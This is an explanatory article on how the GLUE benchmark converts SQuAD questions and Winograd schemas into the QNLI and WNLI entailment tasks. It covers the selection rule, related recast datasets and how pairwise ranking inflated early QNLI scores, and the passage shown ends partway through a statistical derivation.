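# How GLUE turns question answering and pronoun resolution into entailment tasks, and what the scores show about language models

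## Entailment as a common format for language tasks

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark for computer systems that process English text, made up of nine tasks with a common scoring scheme. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in 2018, and Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) describe its design in *GLUE*. All nine tasks come from existing datasets, but two were converted to a new form for GLUE. QNLI began as a reading-comprehension dataset, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. WNLI began as a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In GLUE, both consist of sentence pairs with a yes-or-no label. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, which has an older name, recognizing textual entailment (RTE).

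Entailment in this sense is a relation between two texts, a *premise* that the reader takes as given and a *hypothesis* to be judged against it. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone who read the premise would typically conclude that the hypothesis is true. For example, the premise "Ann sold her car to Ben on Friday" entails "Ben bought a car", contradicts "Ben has never bought a car", and is neutral towards "Ben paid in cash", which may or may not be true. Datasets with three-way labels distinguish entailment, contradiction and neutral. Datasets with two-way labels, including QNLI and WNLI, merge contradiction and neutral into "not entailed", so that label can mean either that the hypothesis is false or that the premise leaves it open.

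The word "typically" makes this relation looser than entailment in logic, where the hypothesis must be true in every situation where the premise is true. The people who first turned entailment into a shared test chose the looser definition deliberately.

### How other tasks came to look like entailment

In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran the first RTE challenge for PASCAL, a research network funded by the European Community. They explained in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that most language applications have to cope with the many ways people can express the same meaning. But researchers in question answering, translation and summarisation each built their own methods and measured them inside their own application, which made the methods hard to compare. The organisers proposed entailment as the common core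 of these applications. A system that answers "cars" to the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" gives a good answer if it can point to a text that entails "Peugeot manufactures cars", such as a news sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory. A sentence in a summary is redundant if the other sentences entail it. A correct machine translation and a human translation of the same text should entail each other.

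Annotators collected the challenge's pairs in seven settings, each modelled on an application. For question answering, they took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a text that a question-answering system had returned, "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague". They combined the question and answer into a hypothesis, "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". For information extraction, which fills database fields from text, they wrote the target fact as a sentence. For example, a report that guerrillas killed a peasant entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian". For translation, they paired an automatic translation with a human one and used either as the premise.

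A second annotator then judged every pair without seeing where it came from. The two agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. They also removed about 13% that looked controversial, which left 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test, half of them true. Sixteen groups entered systems, and most got between 50% and 60% of the labels right, where blind guessing gets 50%. A program based on little more than the number of words the two texts shared reached 56.8%, about level with several entries that used logical provers. The idea that many tasks reduce to entailment was attractive from the start, but these first scores gave little evidence that systems were doing the inference the organisers had in mind.

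Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, still describes RTE as a unified framework for comparing how well different systems handle meaning. For the first two PASCAL challenges, people converted examples into entailment pairs by hand. White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), in *Inference is Everything*, showed that a program could do this if someone had already annotated the meaning of the sentences for another purpose.

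One of White and colleagues' sources was a set of ratings of the roles that people and things play in events. Annotators read a sentence such as "The antibody killed the virus" and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing. White and colleagues turned the rating question into the statement "The antibody caused the killing to happen", paired it with the original sentence, and marked the pair as entailed because the rating was high. Another source was a collection of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, which works much as WNLI does. Their program made two hypotheses from each sentence, one entailed and one not. For "The bird ate the pie and it died", one hypothesis said that the bird died and the other that the pie died.

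The three converted datasets contained 312,873 pairs in total. One annotator checked 100 random pairs from each and found the labels right for 98% of the pronoun pairs, 94% of the role pairs and 85% of the pairs from the third source, a set of paraphrases. The same annotator found 91% of labels right in SNLI, the large Stanford entailment dataset whose hypotheses crowdworkers had written. This was a small check by one person, but it suggests that converting data by template need not produce worse labels than having crowdworkers write the hypotheses. White and colleagues also trained a neural network on each of the four datasets in turn. All four versions scored between 48.8% and 50.7% on the pronoun test, which is chance, so the network could learn the format without learning to resolve pronouns.

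Turning existing data into labelled entailment pairs is called *recasting*. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, trace the word to Glickman's 2006 thesis, where it referred to the hand-made PASCAL pairs. White and colleagues came up with the term independently and used it only for automatic conversion. Poliak and colleagues use it for both manual and automatic conversion, and recast 13 datasets.

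### SQuAD and the Winograd schemas before conversion

QNLI is based on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles. They showed crowdworkers one paragraph at a time and asked them to write up to five questions about it in their own words, on a web page that blocked copying and pasting. For each question, the workers highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered it. The dataset has 107,785 questions, and the answer to each is a *span*, a stretch of consecutive words in the paragraph.

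One of the paragraphs describes precipitation as condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A system gets no list of options, so it has to choose among all the possible spans in the paragraph. Here it also has to recognize that "under" indicates a cause rather than a place.

Rajpurkar and colleagues already described SQuAD in terms close to entailment. They wrote that a SQuAD passage entails the answer, whereas a passage in a fill-in-the-blank dataset merely suggests it. But a SQuAD passage is a whole paragraph, while QNLI pairs each question with one sentence at a time. This difference matters because, in a sample of 192 questions that they labelled by hand, 13.6% needed information from more than one sentence.

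WNLI is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). A *Winograd schema* is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, contains the best-known example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The system must say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who used a sentence of this sort in his work on language understanding in 1972.

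The pairing prevents a program from scoring well with a simple rule, such as always choosing the most recent noun or the subject of the sentence. Such a rule gives the same answer for both versions of a schema, so it is wrong for one of them. Since the test takes one version of each pair at random, the rule scores 50% on average. Levesque and colleagues also excluded schemas that a program could solve from word associations alone. This rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills cannot be pregnant and so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They thought the remaining schemas would require background knowledge, such as what it takes for one object to fit inside another, and that a system should score close to 100% before anyone credited it with human-level understanding.

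They offered the challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Their main complaint about that test was that it rewards deception and evasive small talk. The paper also has a section on RTE, where they call their proposal "a variant of the RTE" that does without an explicit notion of entailment. They liked that the entailment format requires yes-or-no answers, which a system cannot evade by making conversation. But they objected that RTE defines entailment too loosely. If a news item reports the recovery of Munch's painting "The Scream", most people would accept that the painting was worth more than $1,000, yet the text does not strictly entail it, and people taking the test would need training to sort out such cases. They also thought that in practice the RTE pairs were too easy. In one pair from the challenge data, the system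 has to decide whether a report of at least 35 deaths supports the claim that at least 30 people died.

GLUE then put the schemas back into entailment, the format their inventors had tried to avoid. WNLI asks whether the original sentence entails a copy of it with one candidate in place of the pronoun. The conversion works only under the loose definition of entailment. Levesque and colleagues themselves allow that the less natural reading of a schema is far-fetched but possible, since councillors in a bizarre town might advocate violence and refuse the demonstrators a permit to express that view. In strict logic, then, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun entails neither of its completed copies. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a later history by some of the people who built the schemas, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues point out that the conversion also makes the task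 less natural. Readers resolve pronouns all the time without noticing, but nobody outside a test labels pairs of sentences as entailment or contradiction, or marks the span that answers a question.

### What GLUE contains and how it scores systems

Wang and colleagues wanted to reward systems whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. A system can work in any way, as long as it accepts both single sentences and pairs of sentences and returns a prediction. The nine tasks differ greatly in the amount of data they have.

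| Task | Input | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | one sentence | whether it is grammatical English | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | one sentence | whether a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | sentence pair | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| QQP | sentence pair | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 |
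| STS-B | sentence pair | how similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| MNLI | sentence pair | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | sentence pair | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 5,400 |
| RTE | sentence pair | entailed or not entailed | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | sentence pair | whether a sentence entails its copy with the pronoun replaced | 634 | 146 |

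GLUE's RTE task combines data from four of the annual entailment challenges, including the first, the 2005 PASCAL challenge. Four of GLUE's nine tasks are inference tasks, and two of those were converted from question answering and pronoun resolution.

To enter, a team runs its system on the test sentences and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which scores them. The test labels for four of the datasets had never been public, so nobody could train on them or tune a system against them. For WNLI, the makers of the Winograd collection privately supplied new test examples derived from fiction books.

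The site reports a score for each of the nine tasks and an overall score, which is their average. Every task counts equally, whatever its size. WNLI is scored on only 146 sentence pairs, so one more correct answer there adds about 0.08 points to a system's overall score. The same gain on QNLI takes about 37 more correct answers. Anyone who wanted to climb the leaderboard therefore had a strong reason to work on WNLI.

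For most GLUE tasks, including QNLI and WNLI, the score is *accuracy*, the percentage of test examples that the system labels correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, usually the *majority baseline*, which is the accuracy of a system that always gives the most common label. This baseline is 50% on QNLI, where the labels are evenly split, and 65.1% on WNLI, where most of the test pairs are not entailed. A score of 65% would therefore be well above the baseline on QNLI but no better than it on WNLI. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues tried in 2018 beat the majority baseline on WNLI, while the same systems scored between 70.8% and 79.8% on QNLI. A second measure can help when labels are uneven. GLUE uses only accuracy for WNLI, but it scores CoLA with a correlation coefficient that gives uninformed guessing a zero, and on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC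 and QQP, it adds a measure that focuses on the positive label.

GLUE deliberately includes some tasks with few training examples. A neural network trained from scratch can learn little from the 634 training pairs of WNLI, and Wang and colleagues expected that such tasks would eventually make training from scratch uncompetitive. The alternative is to start with a *pretrained* model, which has already learned from a large amount of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. *Fine-tuning* then adapts the model to one task by training it further on that task's labelled examples. Most systems that later scored high on GLUE worked this way. A common format is convenient for them because the same model can read two pieces of text and output a label, whether the pair came from a news archive, a reading test or a pronoun puzzle.

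### Why convert at all

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), published the same year as GLUE, recast ten tasks as question answering instead of entailment. Its benchmark, decaNLP, gives a system a context and a question and expects an answer in words. SQuAD fits without any change. For translation, the context is an English text and the question asks for its German translation. For entailment, the premise becomes the context, and the hypothesis goes into the question along with the words "Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?". The Winograd schemas stay questions, much as their inventors wrote them, but McCann and colleagues edited them so that every answer is a single word from the context. A system's total is the sum of its ten task scores, each between 0 and 100.

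Question answering is a more flexible format than entailment because it can cover translation and summarization, whose outputs an entailment label cannot express. But its scoring is less uniform, since a summary and a database query need different measures of success, and a system has to produce an answer instead of picking a label. Wang and colleagues called decaNLP "a more ambitious but less immediately practical goal" and preferred to stay close to the methods people were already using. The question-answering format did not make the pronoun puzzles any easier, though. The best model McCann and colleagues tested got 52.4% of the 82 development examples right.

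Researchers were drawn to entailment partly because they hoped this single interface would let them compare systems across tasks and train one model on all of them. They also hoped to get labelled data cheaply. Poliak and colleagues got more than 570,000 labelled pairs from their 13 sources, about as many as SNLI has, and paid for few new judgments because other projects had already done the annotation. The saving matters most where the original labels took expertise. Kocijan and colleagues report that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, wrote about three an hour.

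Researchers also hoped that converting existing datasets would give cleaner data. In SNLI and MNLI, crowdworkers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, and their writing habits can give the label away. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported that a model that never saw the premise got 69% on SNLI, about twice the majority baseline. When a template produces the hypothesis, no worker writes it with a label in mind, but the converted dataset keeps whatever unevenness its source had, as Poliak and colleagues acknowledged about their own collection. How clean the data is also depends on who wrote the source. The Winograd schemas came from a few researchers who were trying to remove giveaway words, while the questions in QNLI came from SQuAD's crowdworkers, who had about four minutes for each paragraph and had just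 read the sentence that held the answer.

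## How QNLI is built from SQuAD

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, and the questions tend to reuse its words. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) compared five question-answering datasets and found that, on average, 75% of the words in a SQuAD question also appear in its paragraph, the highest share of the five. The share was 46% for MovieQA, which asks about film plots. If the sentence most similar to the question usually contains the answer, a program given question-sentence pairs from SQuAD can score well by comparing words, with little understanding of either text. Wang and colleagues selected the pairs for QNLI so that one version of this strategy would do no better than random guessing.

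### The conversion step by step

The conversion starts from a paragraph, a question, and the answer that a crowdworker highlighted in the paragraph. The first three steps produce labelled pairs:

1. Split the paragraph into sentences.
2. Pair the question with every sentence.
3. Label a pair "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer, and "not entailment" if it doesn't.

A paragraph of five sentences gives one positive pair and four negative ones. On data like that, a system that always chose "not entailment" would be right 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues wanted a balanced dataset, and an appendix to their paper gives the rule they used to get one:

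4. Measure how similar the question is to each sentence.
5. Keep every case in which the most similar sentence is *not* the answer sentence.
6. Add an equal number of cases in which the answer sentence is the most similar, but another sentence comes a close second.
7. Drop everything else.

The similarity measure uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Each word has a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. To represent a sentence *s* with words w₁ to wₙ, the program averages the vectors of its words:

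v(s) = (e(w₁) + e(w₂) + … + e(wₙ)) / n

Here e(w) is the GloVe vector of the word w. The program does the same for the question and compares the two averages. Wang and colleagues do not name the function that compares them, but cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, is the usual choice.

An average of this kind ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same vector. Related words also bring vectors closer together, so a sentence about a lorry will be fairly close to a question about a van even if they share no words.

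The published rule doesn't specify how close a "close second" has to be or which of a question's pairs go into the dataset. For the first, a natural choice is to sort the questions by how far the answer sentence leads and take those with the smallest lead, until there are as many as were kept in step 5. For the second, taking the answer sentence and its strongest rival would give one pair with each label, which fits the even split of labels in QNLI. The example below assumes both choices.

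### A worked example

Take this invented paragraph:

1. The Harlow Bridge crosses the River Tamsin near the town of Orrel.
2. Engineers opened it to traffic in 1931 after four years of work.
3. A flood damaged the bridge in 1953, and the town closed it for eight months.
4. The town painted the bridge green in 1988.

Suppose crowdworkers wrote three questions about it, and the similarity values came out as follows. The values are invented too.

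| Sentence | "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" | "What damaged the bridge in 1953?" | "What colour did the town paint the bridge?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.79 (answer) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.93 (answer) | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 (answer) |

The question about the opening is kept under step 5, because sentence 1 is the most similar to it and contains no date. The question about the damage is kept under step 6, because its answer sentence is the most similar but sentence 4 is only 0.02 behind. The question about the colour is dropped, because its answer sentence leads by 0.10. This leaves four pairs. "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" is paired with sentence 2 as a positive and sentence 1 as a negative, and "What damaged the bridge in 1953?" is paired with sentence 3 as a positive and sentence 4 as a negative.

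A program that always picks the most similar sentence as the answer gets two of the three questions right on the full paragraph, but only one of the two that remain. It also scores 50% on the whole dataset. If step 5 keeps N questions, the program is wrong on all of them and right on all N that step 6 adds, so it scores N out of 2N. The rule alone determines this score, regardless of the properties of English or SQuAD.

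The guarantee covers only this one measure. The selection rule doesn't stop a program from comparing the question and sentence in other ways, such as giving rare words more weight or looking for a date when the question starts with "when". Even a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on the same averaged GloVe vectors got 72.1% of the QNLI test pairs right. It had both vectors, their difference and their product, whereas the selection rule reduces the comparison to one number.

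The rule may also introduce a new cue. Step 6 admits a question only if the answer sentence has a narrow lead, while step 5 admits questions where a wrong sentence leads by any amount. Any sentence far ahead of the others for a question in QNLI is therefore a wrong one. In the example, sentence 1 leads the true answer by 0.12 on the question about the opening, and no surviving question has its answer sentence that far ahead. A program that compared all of a question's sentences, and was designed using knowledge of the rule, could reject any clear leader and so beat 50% with the same measure the rule was meant to neutralise. A system that reads each pair alone could not do this.

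### The shorter description

The main text of the GLUE paper, which is the version most people will have read, describes the selection as filtering out pairs with "low lexical overlap" between question and sentence. This suggests a different procedure from the rule in the appendix. An overlap filter would look at each pair by itself and discard it if the two texts had too few words in common. The answer sentence for the bridge question about the opening has the lowest similarity in its column, so an overlap filter would remove it first. The rule in the appendix keeps it because it has the answer but doesn't look like the question.

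The QNLI data matches the appendix's description better. One row pairs the question "In what year did Robert Louis Stevenson die?" with a sentence about missionaries who arrived in Samoa in 1830. The two share no content words, so a filter for low overlap should have removed the pair.

*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a Turkish counterpart to GLUE, nevertheless repeats the shorter description of QNLI. Its own version, TrQNLI, uses a much simpler rule. For each positive pair, the researchers took one other sentence from the same paragraph as the negative. The questions came from a language model called Snowflake Arctic, which wrote ten questions with answers for each of about 24,000 paragraphs from Turkish Wikipedia. Human annotators reviewed a subset and threw out weak items, leaving about 140,000. No paragraph appears in both the training and test data.

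This gives an even split of labels, and the two sentences are at least about the same subject. But the answer sentence can still be the one that looks more like the question. With the bridge paragraph, all three questions would be kept, and the sentence most similar to the question would contain the answer for two of them, whichever negative the researchers drew. The Turkish task probably rewards simple matching more than QNLI does, but we would need to test the data to know by how much.

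### Rows from the dataset

The current release of QNLI, hosted on Hugging Face, has 104,743 training pairs, 5,463 development pairs and 5,463 test pairs. The first release had about 108,000 training pairs and 11,000 each for development and test. GLUE replaced it because ranking systems could exploit a flaw in it, as the next section explains.

Each QNLI row has a question, a sentence and a label, where 0 means entailment and 1 means not entailment. WNLI reverses these codes, so a program that uses the same codes for both tasks will mark every right answer on one of them as wrong.

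Two rows with the label 0 show how much positive pairs can differ. One has the question "How was the Everton FC's crest redesign received by fans?" Its sentence says that supporters received the redesign poorly, and that 91% of the responses to a poll on an Everton fan site were negative. Nearly every important word in the question, or a close relative of it, appears in the sentence. The other question is "What is essential for the mating of the elements that create radio waves?" Its sentence says that an antenna is "required" in every radio device, whether it sends or receives, to "couple" the device's electrical side with the electromagnetic field. A system has to match "essential" to "required" and "mating" to "couple", because "radio" is the only content word that appears in both.

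The Stevenson row has the label 1. Its sentence contains a year and is set in Samoa, where Stevenson died, but the year is 1830, two decades before he was born. In another row with the label 1, the question is "When did the third Digimon series begin?" The sentence describes *Digimon Tamers*, the third series, as darker and more realistic than the two seasons before it. A careful reader could work out that this is the third series, but the sentence gives no date.

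Other negatives share some of the question's wording as well as its subject. In one example from the copy of the data on Hugging Face, the question is which aircraft are not suitable for use close to American ground troops. The sentence paired with it describes ground-attack aircraft that the US Air Force often deploys near those troops to support them. Both contain "aircraft", "ground" and "proximity", but the sentence is about aircraft that do operate there, not those that shouldn't. A system that overlooked the "not" in the question would probably choose the wrong label.

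### What the conversion changes

In QNLI, "entailment" means that the sentence contains the answer to the question, and "not entailment" means that it doesn't. The name "entailment" doesn't quite fit any of these rows, because a question like "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" is not a statement and can't be entailed. A sentence can't contradict a question either, so QNLI has no contradictions. MNLI uses "entailment" in its usual sense, so a system trained on both tasks is trained on one label with two meanings.

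The label can be read as real entailment with the answer left blank. A sentence then gets the positive label if it entails at least one statement made from the question and an answer, such as "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931". This seems the most charitable interpretation of what Wang and colleagues intended. By this interpretation, many of the labels are right and some are doubtful.

Doubtful examples often come from splitting the paragraph into sentences. Sentence 2 of the invented paragraph says that engineers opened "it" in 1931, and the paragraph makes clear that "it" is the bridge. In a QNLI row the sentence stands alone, so "it" could be a tunnel. A reader would still guess that the sentence answers the question, since the question mentions a bridge and somebody must have paired the two for a reason, but strictly the sentence no longer entails the answer.

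It is hard to say how often this happens. Demszky and colleagues examined 100 SQuAD examples that they had converted by their own method and put 27 in a category for reasoning across sentences, about twice the share that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their sample. Both samples are small, and neither went through the QNLI selection. The selection probably raises the share, because a sentence that says "it" instead of naming the subject of the question tends to look less like the question, and step 5 keeps every question whose answer sentence does not rank first.

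Labels can also be wrong because a highlighted answer such as "1931" may appear in several sentences of a paragraph. If the program labels by matching the string, it wrongly gives a positive label to a sentence that mentions 1931 in another connection. If it labels by the place the crowdworker highlighted, it avoids this error but wrongly gives a negative label to a second sentence that also states the opening date. The GLUE paper does not specify which method it uses. Either way, the label depends on where the answer appears, and nobody judged whether the sentence answers the question.

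The system also no longer has to find the exact span. It can label the Everton row correctly without deciding whether the answer is "poorly" or the 91% from the poll. According to Hugging Face's description of the task, QNLI removes this requirement but also drops two assumptions that make SQuAD easier, namely that the answer is always in the text and that shared words are a reliable cue.

This is partly right. A SQuAD system can return its best candidate even if it finds none of them convincing, because one of them must be right. A QNLI system that reads each pair alone must decide each time whether the sentence contains the answer. The claim about shared words is true only in the limited sense of the coin toss above. But some of these changes make the task harder and others make it easier, and GLUE scores every row separately, so a system may mark both of a question's sentences as containing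 the answer, or neither. An accuracy on QNLI therefore can't be converted into a score on SQuAD.

### Rewriting the question as a statement

Demszky and colleagues made question answering fit the ordinary definition of entailment by turning each question and its answer into a statement, as the PASCAL annotators had done by hand. For example, "Who called Taylor?" and the answer "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor". The statement is the hypothesis, and the premise entails it if the answer is correct. They use the whole passage as the premise, so it still includes the text that shows what a pronoun such as "it" refers to.

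Turning a question and its answer into a statement is difficult. To combine "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's" into "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries", a program has to work out that "where" belongs with "go", not "buy", and add "to" before the shop's name. Demszky and colleagues first wrote a program that parses the question, finds the question word, the main verb and any auxiliary such as "does", and rearranges them by rule. It produced some odd English, such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". Some choices can't be made by rule, since people work at WHO but at *the* UN.

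Paid crowdworkers then wrote statements, some from scratch and others by correcting the program's drafts. They saw only the question and the answer, so that they wouldn't add facts from the passage. In a check of 100 statements of each kind, 91% of those written from scratch were grammatical and complete, compared with 97% of the corrected drafts. Most of the training examples are therefore corrected drafts. The evaluation examples were all written from scratch, so that the program would not be measured against statements influenced by its own drafts.

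With about 100,000 such examples, mostly from SQuAD, they trained a neural network to do the rewriting. Its output matched a human version word for word in roughly half the cases, beating the rule-based program by 6.2 percentage points on average. Exact matching is a strict test because a statement can often be phrased well in more than one way. Crowdworkers rated the sentences for grammar from 1 to 5, giving the network 3.9, the program 3.8 and human writers 4.6. Some of the network's mistakes change the meaning. In one case, a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall became a statement that he "shot into the wall".

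The method produced more than 500,000 pairs from five datasets. Its weakness is that it needs wrong answers to make negative pairs. MovieQA and RACE, a collection of English exams, are multiple-choice and include wrong answers. SQuAD and the other two datasets, which together have about 300,000 of the questions, include only right ones. Questions that a passage can't answer could also be used to make negatives, and a later extension of SQuAD contains some. The QNLI procedure instead takes its negatives from the other sentences in the paragraph. It may be less faithful to the idea of entailment, but it works on SQuAD without any wrong answers.

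Demszky and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers produce statements that don't follow from the passage. Crowdworkers rated how likely the statement was to be true, given the passage, in 2,000 MovieQA pairs. They rated more than 90% of the statements made from correct answers as more likely true than false, and about 80% of those made from wrong answers as unlikely. About a fifth of the negatives therefore have a questionable label, presumably because a wrong answer to a question can still be true of the film. A wrong answer doesn't guarantee a contradiction either, so the researchers used only two labels.

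On the same 2,000 pairs, they looked for the clues to the label that other researchers had found in SNLI and MNLI. Words like "no" and "never" no longer marked the non-entailed statements, and a statement's length had little to do with its label. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one of the five sources, and the check covers the habits of people asked to write hypotheses, which may differ from those of the people who wrote MovieQA's wrong options.

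### Asking people whether a sentence supports the answer

Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, used single sentences, as QNLI does, but had people judge each one. They took multiple-choice science questions, most from a crowdsourced set and some from 4th and 8th grade school exams, and rewrote each question and its correct answer by hand as a statement. For example, a question asking how stems transport water to other parts of a plant, with the correct answer "through a system of tubes", became "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes."

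For each statement, Khot and colleagues retrieved the 40 best-matching sentences from a large collection of web text. Five crowdworkers judged whether each sentence fully supported the answer, partly supported it, or was unrelated. A sentence about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in the xylem of a tree supports the statement about stems. An instruction to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing under water does not, although it mentions stems, water and tubing. The researchers kept a sentence only if at least four of the five workers agreed, and discarded those with partial support.

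Their neutral examples include some that QNLI's procedure could easily have mislabelled. One statement is that cutting down forests leads to longer periods of drought, and a retrieved sentence says that trees died during periods of drought and prairie plants took their place. The sentence contains the answer, "drought", so a program that matched strings would have marked the pair as positive. The workers marked it as neutral because the sentence doesn't say that cutting down forests causes drought.

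The answer's position alone also can't show whether a sentence gives only partial support. SciTail leaves out a pair in which the claim says that plasma makes up the sun and other stars, as well as lightning and the northern lights, but the retrieved sentence covers only the sun and stars. QNLI has no category for partial support, so a sentence that contains the answer but answers only part of the question counts as a full positive.

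The judgments also show that retrieval is a weak signal of support. Even among questions with at least one supporting sentence, only 16.6% of the retrieved sentences supported the answer, although all of them shared words with it. About 43% of the 3,234 questions had no supporting sentence and were excluded.

This care made SciTail small. Workers judged 115,564 sentences five times each, which yielded 27,026 pairs, 10,101 entailed and 16,925 neutral. QNLI has about four times as many pairs and needed no new judgments. SciTail's pairs also draw on only 1,834 statements, so the same hypothesis recurs with different premises. Supporting sentences still contain more of the statement's words than neutral ones do, on average 67% against 48%, leaving out common words like "the". Khot and colleagues had people check the meaning of every pair, but they did not select pairs to even out this overlap,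 whereas the QNLI rule does so for one measure of similarity.

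## How ranking raised QNLI scores

By late 2019 the best systems labelled 99% of QNLI's test pairs correctly, up from 79.8% for the best system in the original GLUE paper. Much of that rise came from better pretrained models, but the top systems also changed the task. They used *pairwise ranking*, in which a system collects several sentences for the same question, scores them against each other, and marks the best one as positive, instead of judging each pair alone.

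### Ranking on the first release

Wang and colleagues mention the problem only in a footnote, where they write that an earlier release of QNLI had an artifact that allowed it to be "solved as an easier task" and that the updated release removes this possibility. They don't say what the artifact was.

The best evidence comes from *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019), in which a Microsoft team ranked sentences in the first release of QNLI. The team started from BERT, which Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia by having it fill in missing words, and trained it further on all the GLUE tasks together. They named the result MT-DNN. For QNLI, they borrowed a method from search engines, which have to put the best result for a query at the top of a list.

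For each question Q and candidate sentence A, BERT reads the two texts together and produces a list of numbers that represents the pair. A set of learned weights turns that list into one number, the relevance score Rel(Q, A). Training then looks at all of a question's candidates at once:

P(A⁺ | Q) = exp(γ · Rel(Q, A⁺)) / Σ exp(γ · Rel(Q, A′))

A⁺ is the sentence that contains the answer, and the sum runs over every candidate A′, including A⁺. The constant γ controls how sharply the formula favours the highest score, and Liu, He and colleagues set it to 1. The formula, known as a softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises −log P(A⁺ | Q) over all questions, which pushes the score of the answer sentence above those of its rivals. If there is only one rival, A⁻, and γ is 1, the formula becomes

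P(A⁺ | Q) = 1 / (1 + exp(Rel(Q, A⁻) − Rel(Q, A⁺)))

so only the difference between the two scores matters. An ordinary classifier has to compare each score with a fixed cut-off instead.

The question "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" from the invented paragraph shows why ranking helps. Its answer sentence says that engineers opened "it" in 1931, and the rival sentence says which river the bridge crosses. Suppose a model gives the answer sentence a 40% chance of containing the answer, because it never names the bridge, and gives the rival 20%. A classifier with a 50% cut-off marks both sentences as negative and gets one row wrong. A ranker marks the sentence with the higher score as positive and gets both rows right. If it scores the rival higher, it gets both rows wrong.

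Liu, He and colleagues reported these accuracies on the development data:

| System | How it was trained for QNLI | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | classifying each pair alone | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| BERT-large with ranking | ranking a question's candidates | 96.1 | not reported |
| MT-DNN | ranking on the first release | 97.4 | 92.9 |

Ranking alone raised BERT-large from 90.5% to 96.1%, which removed more than half of its errors. Also training on the other GLUE tasks added another 1.3 points. Liu, He and colleagues took the jump as evidence of "the importance of problem formulation". On the second release of QNLI, MT-DNN was only half a point ahead of BERT-large, presumably because it had to classify each pair separately.

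### What the flaw probably was

The first release of QNLI expired on 30 January 2019, according to Liu, He and colleagues. They list 5,700 pairs in each of its development and test sets, about half the 11,000 in GLUE's first description. In the widely used PyTorch library, *Source code for torchtext.datasets.qnli* downloads the replacement as a file named QNLIv2.

In the notes accompanying the code for *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (MT-DNN), the Microsoft team tells anyone who wants to rank sentences as the paper does to use the old QNLI data. This suggests that the first release kept each question's candidate sentences in the same file, where anyone could group them by question and compare them. The second release probably separated the candidates, so the test file usually had only one sentence per question.

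This is an inference from how people used the two releases. It fits the selection rule in the GLUE paper, which produces natural pairs of an answer sentence and a competing sentence. It also fits how later systems got ranking to work again, by looking for candidates in the training file. But the releases may also differ in other ways. BERT-large scored 1.9 points higher on the second release without any ranking, and none of these papers explains why.

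### How much the format alone should help

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of the jump from 90.5% to 96.1% could come from comparing sentences. Suppose a system scores every pair, and the scores of positive and negative pairs follow two normal distributions with the same spread and averages d standard deviations apart. A larger d means the system is better at telling positive pairs from negative ones.

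A classifier does best with a cut-off halfway between the two averages. It gets a positive pair right unless the score falls more than d/2 below the positive average, and it gets a negative pair right unless the score rises more than d/2 above the negative average. So

classification accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average.

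A ranker is right whenever the positive sentence scores higher than the negative one. If the two scores vary independently, the difference between them has an average of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. This gives

ranking accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

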